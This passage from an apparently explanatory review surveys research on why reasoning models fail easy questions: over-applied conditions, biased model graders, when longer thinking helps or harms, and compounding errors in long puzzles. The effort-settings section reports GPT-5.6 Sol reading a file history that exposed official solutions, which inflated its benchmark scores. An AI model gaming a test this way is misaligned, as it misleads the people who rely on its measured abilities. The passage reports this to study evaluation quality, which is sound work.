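The gain disappeared on the matched pairs. Listing preconditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged when the condition held, but made it over-apply conditions 4.9 percentage points more often. Its selectivity fell by 0.04. The pairs, the answer format and the scoring all changed between the two tests, so the team can't tell which change explains the different results.

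Three general instructions were tested on four models: to think step by step, to list preconditions, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could easily explain. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its score by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, cut R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. R1's accuracy when the condition held did not change, so an ordinary test would not have detected the drop.

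Jo's reasoning framework made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better at the car wash question, but these results raise the question of whether the model would recommend walking for an errand that doesn't require the car. Only a version with such an errand could show this, because the right answer to the car wash question is always "drive".

Stating the condition outright in the prompt was more effective, raising accuracy from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout and from 87% to 98% for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding an irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the content of the condition and not just from a longer prompt.

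Models can answer wrongly even when the prompt states the condition. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested four models on 500 questions about everyday choices, with the decisive constraint included in each prompt. Gemini chose wrongly 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model 36.4%. At least one of the four was wrong on 211 of the questions.

### When the grader over-applies the condition

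Researchers often use a language model to mark free-form answers and tell it what each question is meant to test. On condition-free questions, that information can produce the error they want to measure. In one test, GPT-5.4 marked 480 answers whose choices a simple program had already identified. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it agreed with the program every time. When it was also given a note about the original condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to condition-free questions as wrong.

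This bears on a companion study by three members of the same team. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used Qwen3-32B to mark every answer and reported that all the prompts they tried caused heavy over-application. For the instruction to think step by step, the two studies disagree enormously:

| Model | Rise in over-application, marked by a language model (Li and colleagues) | Rise in over-application, read by a program (*The Model Says Walk*) |
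|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 points | 0.3 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 points | −0.5 points |

The marking is the most likely explanation, although the scenarios and dates also differed. Models given these prompts usually mentioned the condition whether or not it applied, and the judge may have marked the mention as a wrong choice. The matched pairs give the better estimate because a program can read a choice between two options without interpreting it. The pairs support the claim that such prompts rarely help, but not that they do great harm.

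A model also judged the answers in the 500-prompt test, but it was told when a condition had been removed. Two people re-marked a sample of the answers. They agreed with the model judge 75% and 87% of the time when the condition had been removed, and 89 to 97% of the time on the rest. The test's scores for prompts without the condition are therefore less certain than its scores by kind of condition.

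### Whether reasoning models are more selective

Of the ten models tested on the matched pairs, Llama 4 Scout had the lowest selectivity and was the only one not released as a reasoning model. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before answering, had one of the highest. Defenders of reasoning-focused training would expect this pattern.

But the reasoning models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4 scored 0.64 and 0.61, roughly midway between Llama's 0.41 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.88. On presence conditions in the 500-prompt test, GPT-OSS-120B was right 31.7% of the time, barely more than Llama's 29.4% and less than the smaller GPT-OSS model's 41.7%. Reasoning training alone therefore does not explain why the best models did better than the others.

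The test cannot isolate the effect of reasoning-focused training, because the models come from different developers, differ in size and data, and do not include a version of R1 without that training. Each model also ran on its provider's default reasoning setting, which may mean long reasoning for one model and little or none for another. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 might be more selective about which conditions it applies, or it might over-apply them even more.

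Li and colleagues tried to measure the effect of thinking and reported that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on condition-free questions fell from 60% to 4% or less with thinking on. This is not strong evidence that reasoning makes models over-apply conditions, because R1's accuracy also fell, from 76% to between 17% and 20%, even though R1 always reasons and the thinking setting had no effect on it. Something other than thinking must have caused R1's drop, and it may have caused the other drops too. One of the reported accuracies for Claude is also below zero, which is impossible.

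The ten models include no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but each of their 1,145 items contains an obstacle. A model that treated every request as if it contained an obstacle would do well on them, because they include no ordinary requests that it would get wrong.

### What the answers reveal about the process

Perfect selectivity would show that a model's answer depends on the fact that changed, but the model might have learned to associate that fact directly with one of the options without reasoning about the condition. Choosing between two options also differs from giving advice, where a model can mention the condition, ask a question or recommend both. Publicity about the car wash question may have helped models on similar scenarios, though over-applying what they learned would lower their selectivity.

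Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect, from the internal activity of two open-weight models, whether a prompt contained the condition. It was 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Yet the strength of the classifier's signal hardly predicted how strongly each model favoured the right answer. The classifier may have partly learned differences in wording between prompts with and without the condition, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the models represented the condition itself.

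In a second experiment, the researchers recorded a model's activity on a prompt that stated the condition, then inserted that activity while the model processed the version that left the condition unstated. In Qwen3-14B, the right answer went from about 4 times as likely as the tempting one to about 2,400 times as likely, but in GPT-OSS-20B little changed. Li and colleagues conclude that models contain knowledge of the condition but fail to use it. The experiment supports this for Qwen3-14B, but for GPT-OSS-20B it shows only that changing one layer was not enough to make the right answer much more likely.

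In Wu and colleagues' results, models sometimes recognised the obstacle in their replies but carried out the impossible task anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the items, GPT-5.5 on 21.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.5%. GLM-5.1 recognised the obstacle and refused on another 27.1%. So neither a right answer nor a wrong one shows whether the model noticed the condition.

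## When longer thinking helps, does nothing or does harm

When a reasoning model gets an easy question wrong, the simplest remedy to try is letting it think longer, because that requires no new training. This can help if the model skipped a step, but not if it missed a detail or never learned a fact it needed. Longer thinking can also lead a model to abandon a correct first answer.

A small calculation shows why that last risk is greatest on easy questions. Suppose that each time a model rechecks its answer, it corrects a wrong answer with probability a and abandons a right one with probability b. If p is the chance that its current answer is right, the chance after one more check is:

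p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose each check corrects a wrong answer with probability a and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability b. After many checks, the model's accuracy, p, approaches a/(a + b), whatever its starting value. If a is 30% and b is 3%, that limit is about 91%. After five checks, a model that starts at 60% reaches about 87%, but a model that starts at 99% falls to about 92%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real checks are not independent of one another. But a model that already answers well can lose more accuracy from rechecking than it can gain.

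### Gains that level off

A study of 3D reasoning from October 2026 showed models two views of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked how many different colours it contained. The average accuracy of two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, rose from 49.0% without thinking to 59.2% with a limit of 2,048 thinking tokens, then levelled off. The transcripts suggest that thinking helped because models listed the colours they saw and then counted the list. Once they had completed the list, they had little left to write.

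*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in text. On simple counting questions with misleading numbers added, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B did better with a short stretch of reasoning than with none, but longer reasoning did not improve them further.

Thinking can also greatly improve decisions. *Late but Valuable* (2026) asked models to decide whether to accept what they had or continue. With thinking, they chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases, compared with 74 in a fast mode without thinking. Even with thinking, 44% of the final actions were not the best ones. An earlier, much smaller test of stopping decisions with Haiku 5.5 did not establish that low-effort thinking helped.

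On the easiest questions, longer thinking may not help at all. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models in *OptimalThinkingBench* and found that thinking models often spent hundreds of tokens on the simplest queries without improving their answers. Models without thinking reasoned too little on harder questions.

### Details the model failed to see

Many current models convert an image once into a fixed set of visual tokens. They can shift their attention among these tokens while they reason, but they can't look more closely at the image without tools. If a model misses or misreads a detail, the rest of its reasoning builds on the mistake.

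Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested this with ActiveVision, a set of 17 visual tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly. In one, the model counts separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo. In another, it follows a rope through its crossings and reads the labels along it. Each task has five questions, 85 in all. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, both at their highest effort settings.

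Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the highest setting increased its cost per question nearly a hundredfold and its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two questions to nine. It also solved two questions when the team left out the images, so the images apparently did not help it when reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5 did not improve when the team spent 31 times as much per question.

On three of the tracing tasks, the models usually lost the path within the first two steps, and no model ever traced a full path correctly. On counting tasks, they missed a larger share of the items when there were more to count. When asked to find differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 at medium effort and above reported no differences on nearly every question.

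Models gained more from writing their own image-analysis code than from thinking. Three coding agents scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, though they took 12 to 15 minutes per question. Their code often misread realistic textures, and the agents missed mistakes that were visible in the annotated images they had just produced. An image generator made the pictures and could have changed the right answers, but the human scores suggest this rarely happened.

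#### Model size and thinking on 3D tasks

The October 2026 study compared the effects of size and thinking on 13 tasks. For size, it compared versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, both with thinking off. For thinking, it mainly compared twelve open-weight models with and without a budget of 1,024 tokens. These are some of the results:

| Task | Larger model | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
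| Decide whether an object fits in a container | Much better | 13.8 points better |
| Count the different colours | Much better | 13.9 points better |
| Count the visible floors | Much better | Worse |
| Match an object to its flat projections | Much better | Worse with budgets of 2,048 tokens or more |
| Count all the blocks | Little change | Worse |
| Count the blocks of each colour | Little change | Little change (0.7% to 1.0%) |
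| Identify structural differences | Little change | Little change |

"Much better" means a gain of 18 to 42 points. Larger models also gained that much at finding the most common colours and judging whether an object had a column above a given height. On the other seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points.

Thinking helped most when a model could write down intermediate results, such as a list of colours or an object's dimensions. It lowered accuracy most when the model had to work out how two views fitted together. When the task was to count all the blocks, the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B fell from 37.4% without thinking to 19.8% with 4,096 thinking tokens. In one long transcript, the model kept reconsidering how to align the views. The researchers annotated 44 transcripts that ended in wrong answers and found that the model had misread the image in 42 of them.

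People gave the right number of blocks of every colour 93.3% of the time, and the best model 7.2%. Qwen3.5-27B answered 3.0% correctly, yet a small classifier could recover these numbers for 65.0% of objects from the visual data that reaches its language model. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 similar examples raised its score to 68.6%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in using the visual data, and fine-tuning on the task helped far more than a larger model or longer thinking.

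These tests measure perception at least as much as reasoning, so they don't predict how a model will do on an easy question in plain text. They do show that longer thinking doesn't always fix a model's failures on tasks that people find easy.

*CaveBench* (2026) shows that the same increase in effort can help one model and hurt another. Its six-step questions about images of physical apparatus are harder than elementary ones. On the same 200 questions, moving from low to high effort raised the score of Sol, presumably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The paper suggests that more thinking can draw in more details from the image, including misread ones. This would help a model that reads images well but add errors for one that reads them badly.

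### Facts the model never learned

Missing facts similarly limit what longer thinking can do. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to a search engine. They varied the amount of thinking by changing effort settings or token budgets or, for some open models, by adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. The accuracy of o4-mini hardly changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

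The theoretical reason applies to facts that nobody could infer from the question, such as an obscure person's birthday. If A is the correct answer, M the trained model and T the text it writes, then:

I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

As in Majumdar's reliability ceiling, the quantity I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The model generates the text, so the text can't reveal more about the birthday than the model's parameters contain.

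Despite this limit, thinking can still help a model retrieve a stored fact or combine several facts. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require several steps, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B improved by 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but not between medium and high. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues found that the smaller budgets had often cut off the reasoning, so part of the gain came from letting the models finish.

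Longer thinking also made several models guess more often. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one transcript, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after inventing supporting details. Grok-3 mini made fewer mistakes when it thought longer, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

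Elementary questions rarely depend on an obscure fact, so this limit explains few elementary failures. The growing confidence is more relevant, since writing out more reasoning can also make a model confident in a wrong answer to an easy question.

### How two games became 26

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, much as the Inverse Scaling Prize had looked for tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o-series, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The main tasks were counting two objects despite distracting text, predicting students' grades from their habits, and solving logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives where or likes what.

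In one counting question, someone has a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they were imported. A friend says the number of games is highly unlikely to exceed 38 and highly likely to be divisible by 2. There is a 61% probability that the games came from particular people. How many games are there?

Without thinking, Claude Opus 4 answered 2, which is correct. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it started with the same answer and considered it again later, but its reasoning kept returning to the purpose of the percentages. It then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, partly because 26 is even and below 38. It treated every number in the question as relevant, which is a sensible habit in a maths exam, where questions rarely include irrelevant information.

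#### How the researchers controlled reasoning length

The team used two main methods. In the first, they assigned a thinking budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and told the model "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For the o-series, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. In the second, they let each model decide how long to think, collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

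Each method has a weakness. Few users order a model to use up its budget, so tests that do this may not reflect ordinary use. When the model chooses its own length, confusion may cause the long answer rather than result from it, because a model that makes an early mistake has more to work through. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found that wrong answers on reasoning tests generally came with longer reasoning. Comparing answers to the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that early mistakes led to the longer reasoning.

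| Task and method | Claude models | OpenAI o-series | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with misleading numbers, assigned length | Worse | Flat, or better for o4-mini | Qwen3 and QwQ better, then flat; R1 erratic |
| Counting with misleading numbers, chosen length | Worse | o4-mini worse, others nearly flat | Worse, especially R1 |
| Counting with Python code, assigned length | Worse | Better, but less accurate than Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3 worse, others flat |
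| Logic puzzles, assigned length | Mostly better | Mixed | Mixed |
| Logic puzzles, chosen length | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The evidence that thinking itself does harm is strongest for the Claude models, which got worse at counting even when the researchers set the length of their thinking. With misleading numbers, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. It also got worse in a third test, where the researchers told it that it did not have to use the whole thinking budget. R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only when it chose its own length, so some of that drop may reflect confusion that had already begun. The researchers also ran a compressed version of R1, which may be less capable than the original.

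#### Different weaknesses in different models

The Claude models tended to get distracted by irrelevant details. The o-series models resisted those better but were misled by questions that resembled familiar puzzles. For example, one question mentions a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. o3 did poorly when a question resembled a famous paradox like this, apparently because it applied the paradox's solution. Adding more distracting statements improved its accuracy, since they made the paradox harder to recognise.

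Longer thinking did the most harm when the distracting text looked like material for a calculation. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. Longer thinking also made little difference on ordinary school maths problems, with or without simple irrelevant details.

On the grades task, Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without thinking for a student whose actual grade was 7.3. It predicted 6.7 with a short thinking budget and 5 with a long one, because its reasoning increasingly treated the student's nine hours of daily exercise as a problem. Across the dataset, longer thinking made it rely less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the models some students with their actual grades removed this effect in all but o3-mini. The result shows that further reasoning can make a good first guess worse even when it seems plausible,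 though predicting grades isn't an elementary question with one obvious answer.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) found that models were also worse at recognising when a question had no determinable answer if they reasoned before responding. They recognised this 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, 66.5% with the shortest assigned reasoning and 62.1% with the longest. On matched questions that did have an answer, reasoning length made almost no difference. Most of the decline occurred between answering directly and using the shortest reasoning, so a modest limit on thinking would not have prevented it.

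*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises research on why accuracy can rise and then fall as reasoning grows longer. One explanation is that each step adds a chance of error, so extra steps eventually do more harm than good. The best length also gets shorter as models become more capable, so a fixed amount of thinking would be increasingly likely to be too much for an easy question.

#### Failures that grew with model size

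Gema and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. Although larger models had done worse on these tasks, longer thinking mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it. All three models got better at repeating a sentence without correcting its typo. On Memo Trap, which asks for a new ending to a famous quote, o3 and o4-mini improved with thinking. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with thinking than without it, but did not get worse still as it thought longer.

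A likely reason is that a larger model has memorized the usual ending more firmly, whereas thinking doesn't change that memory but lets the model write out the instruction before it answers. Reasoning can therefore fix some mistakes that scaling made worse. It can also introduce mistakes on questions that the model would have got right with a quick answer.

### How a system decides how much to think

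A user or developer can often choose an effort setting or a token limit. Within those limits, the model stops thinking when it produces an end-of-reasoning token, and its training determines when that token becomes likely. According to *DyCon* (2026), newer methods aim to have the model estimate a question's difficulty before or while it answers, then respond quickly to easy questions and think longer about hard ones.

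A model can overestimate or underestimate how much thinking a question needs. It thinks too much about a question about two games because the percentages make the question look complicated. The car wash question looks too simple to need much thought unless the model notices the hidden condition, which it may not do without thinking.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, found evidence that models use more tokens once they run into trouble on a question, instead of planning in advance how to divide them between questions. They gave seven open-weight and DeepSeek models maths exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a single thinking budget for the whole exam. Models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones. Harder questions received more tokens, but this correlation fell from 0.33 on the shortest exams to 0.11 on the longest.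 The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how many tokens it received.

Under that pattern, a model thinks little about a question that causes it no trouble. It can write "walk, because it's only 50 metres" without running into a contradiction that would make it keep thinking. The exams are only indirect evidence for this, since people rarely ask a chatbot 20 maths questions under one budget.

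Models match effort to difficulty to some extent. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B used more reasoning tokens on questions that took people longer to answer, after adjusting for question length. But a model that matches human effort can still fail on questions that both it and people answer quickly, because it may not apply the everyday knowledge that people rely on.

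Teaching models to think less on easy questions can make them worse at hard ones. *When2Think* (2026) reports that two methods for shortening reasoning lowered accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition, LC-R1 by 10.0 points and AdaptThink by 1.3, because they also removed reasoning that hard problems needed. The paper's own method used 27.9% fewer tokens but raised accuracy on the same test from 46.0% to 56.0%.

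#### Effort settings on current models

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, at different effort settings on difficult maths and science questions and on programming tasks. Higher effort often raised the total score, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. On a set of 89 computer tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new ones at extra-high effort but failed eight it had solved at high effort. It ran each task only once per setting, and in repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as chance would produce. The eight losses are therefore weak evidence that higher effort did harm, but they show that it doesn't guarantee success on a task the model solved at lower effort.

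The results for cost are clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues say effort behaves like a fixed multiplier, increasing computation whether or not the task needs it. Models spent some of the extra computation checking their work, but they also checked more on tasks they failed at both low and high effort.

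More effort can also raise a model's score partly by making it better at searching for the answer. In one programming test, the files included a history that could reveal the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, it solved 77.3% of the tasks, compared with 59.1% after the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access.

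The models could not reliably choose the right effort from a description of the task. A simpler procedure, starting at the lowest setting and moving up only if the answer fails a check, worked better. For every model and benchmark, it matched or beat always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. But it depends on having a check, such as a program's tests. Someone who asks whether to walk to the car wash has no such check, so nothing would make a system that first answers "walk" try again.

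## Easy steps in long sequences

Most people can add two small numbers, but few could add 500 in a row without a mistake. When a language model fails at such a task, the cause may be faulty reasoning or an inability to keep carrying out steps correctly over a long sequence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). A model that follows the right method for 80 steps and then goes wrong probably had a workable plan and failed in execution.

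Whether a mistake in a long sequence of easy steps counts as an elementary failure depends on the sequence's length. A careful person with pencil and paper can add 15 two-digit numbers, so a model that can't has failed at something elementary. Few people would get through 2,000 additions without a mistake, so a model that fails there may be no worse than a person.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that its mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the result. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

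n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Once accuracy is high, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests understate progress, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps. They apply the formula to a 2025 finding by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that the length of software tasks models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. The error rate per step would only have to halve in that time to produce this growth.

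Yann LeCun drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it. If every token has a fixed chance of introducing an error that the model can't correct, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Majumdar's limit on long outputs depends on much the same assumptions.

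A model that can correct itself can sustain accuracy over longer tasks. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but immediately repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, and its chance of success falls to 50% after about 693 steps instead of 69. If it can also repair old mistakes, accuracy levels off, as it does with repeated rechecking, instead of approaching zero. With a 1% chance per step of spoiling a correct result and a 50% chance of repairing a wrong one, accuracy settles at about 98%, however long the task is.

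Mistakes may also cluster. A model might make no mistakes in 90% of its runs and get one step in ten wrong in the rest, perhaps because it misread the instructions. Its average accuracy per step would be 99%, but it would complete 69 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, compared with 50% if its mistakes were independent. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, for example if each step becomes harder as the text gets longer. LeCun's argument therefore holds for a model that makes independent mistakes and never repairs them, but it doesn't show that errors must ruin every long answer.

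### Longer versions of the same easy task

In one of the lengthened tasks that Malek and colleagues built, the model receives a logical formula, which joins simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". It also receives four lists that mark each statement true or false, and it has to pick the list that makes the whole formula true. These are the scores for formulas that draw on 16 different statements:

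| Model | 4 levels of nesting | 8 levels | 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| o3 | 100% | 93% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 98% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 50% | 17% |

The three reasoning models did much better than the two ordinary ones at eight levels, but most of that advantage was gone at twelve. o1's score at twelve levels is hard to distinguish from the 25% expected from guessing, because its margin of error is about 12 points. o3 still seemed to be ahead when the formulas drew on 16 statements, but when they drew on eight, it scored 33% and o1 scored 43%.

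Each level can double a formula's size, so a formula with four levels contains at most 16 statements, counting repeats, while one with twelve levels can contain 4,096. Many people would also make mistakes on a formula of that size.

Some of the models' errors were small slips that accumulated. In other cases, the models skipped the steps entirely and looked for quick ways to rule out options, which works only on short formulas. On a related task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, "This is extremely complex, but I'll focus on the overall structure." The compounding formula assumes that the model attempts every step, so it does not describe failures where the model skips them.

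The reasoning models differed much more on letter counting, where o1 succeeded with every paragraph and R1 with almost none. o3, a later model, succeeded with 80% of the shorter paragraphs and 45% of the longer ones. R1 correctly counted a single word in 90% of the longer paragraphs, so it could keep a tally, and its trouble with letters fits the explanation that tokens hide the spelling. But when it had to count six different words at once in those paragraphs, its score fell to 35%, while o1's was 95%.

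R1's scores call for some caution. When asked to negate a formula in which single letters stood for the statements, it scored 15% with four levels of nesting and 82% with twelve. Length can't explain a score below chance on the easiest version. A problem with R1's answer format or the marking seems more likely, and a similar problem may have affected its letter counts.

### Four puzzles that grow

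In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size. A program checked every move.

| Puzzle | What the model has to do | Fewest moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
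| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 when N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to N |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek R1 and V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both versions scored close to zero.

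The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point where the puzzles became too hard for them, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The team called this a scaling limit. The decline was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the team gave them pseudocode for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. This suggests a problem with execution. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence because its pseudocode leads directly to the solution. The Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends, and following it takes far more work than making the 24 moves that solve a puzzle with four checkers of each colour.

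#### Whether compounding explains the collapse

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move makes the share of puzzles solved fall steeply. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and 8% with nine. R1's results look similar. It solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks. Nine disks take about twice as many moves, so a constant error rate would give a success rate of about 0.182², or 3%, and R1 scored close to zero.

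Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mistakes fit the formula less well. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Under a constant error rate, the number of disks should not affect how many moves the model makes before its first mistake. It also made only about four valid moves in a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so models had less chance to learn them. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which uses the same four puzzles, argues that solution length is one of three properties that limit what a model can learn, along with the number of moves available at each point and how local each move's effect is. Many people would find River Crossing with three pairs hard, so a model's failure on it is not clearly elementary.

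### Which findings survive the objections

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek and colleagues note that the reply began as a joke but raised some legitimate concerns.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a puzzle with N pairs and a boat that holds k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used a boat for three in puzzles with six or more pairs, which made them impossible, and counted every answer as a failure. Their revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The main finding still stands, because the models had mostly failed by three pairs.

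Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceed the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks fits within the 64,000-token limit at roughly 41,000 tokens, but 13 disks would require about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues therefore dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, the collapse came at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens.

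Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they reached the token limit, but suggests that they cut their answers short to save space. One transcript includes the remark "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested Tower of Hanoi alone with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, and the paper concludes that a shortage of tokens was not the main cause of failure.

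Cutting answers short is a better explanation for the falling effort. A model that has found the repeating pattern may stop before writing it all out. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* proposes that models implicitly recognise that they can't finish. The decline in effort is real, but its cause is uncertain because the number of tokens doesn't show which explanation is right.

Other critics blamed random sampling, since a model that picks tokens partly at random will eventually pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 so that it always took the most probable token, and it still failed with eight disks. This rerun provides limited evidence because Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks. Without randomness, repeated attempts produce essentially the same answer, so each size amounts to a single trial. But the team also found early failures on the other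 three puzzles, two of which have much shorter solutions.

In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, objected to the interpretation of the results. According to The Decoder, he argues that people and machines both reason somewhere between real thinking and rote memorisation, and that a choice between the two ignores this. These objections do not overturn the finding that models failed on solvable puzzles well within their output limits. The puzzle paper has much weaker support for its suggestion that models may face "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the reported collapse with the gold medals that reasoning models soon won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but adds that later research found such models using superficial shortcuts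 on visual puzzles.

The Apple scores come from models released by early 2025. They show that reasoning-focused training had not made those models reliable over hundreds of moves, but they don't establish where a 2026 model would fail.

### Adding one number at a time

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user supplies a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when they did each separately, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

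With thinking off, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But more than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had at least one mistake by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. This is an elementary failure by the standard of a careful person with pencil and paper, although a person would also find the task harder without notes.

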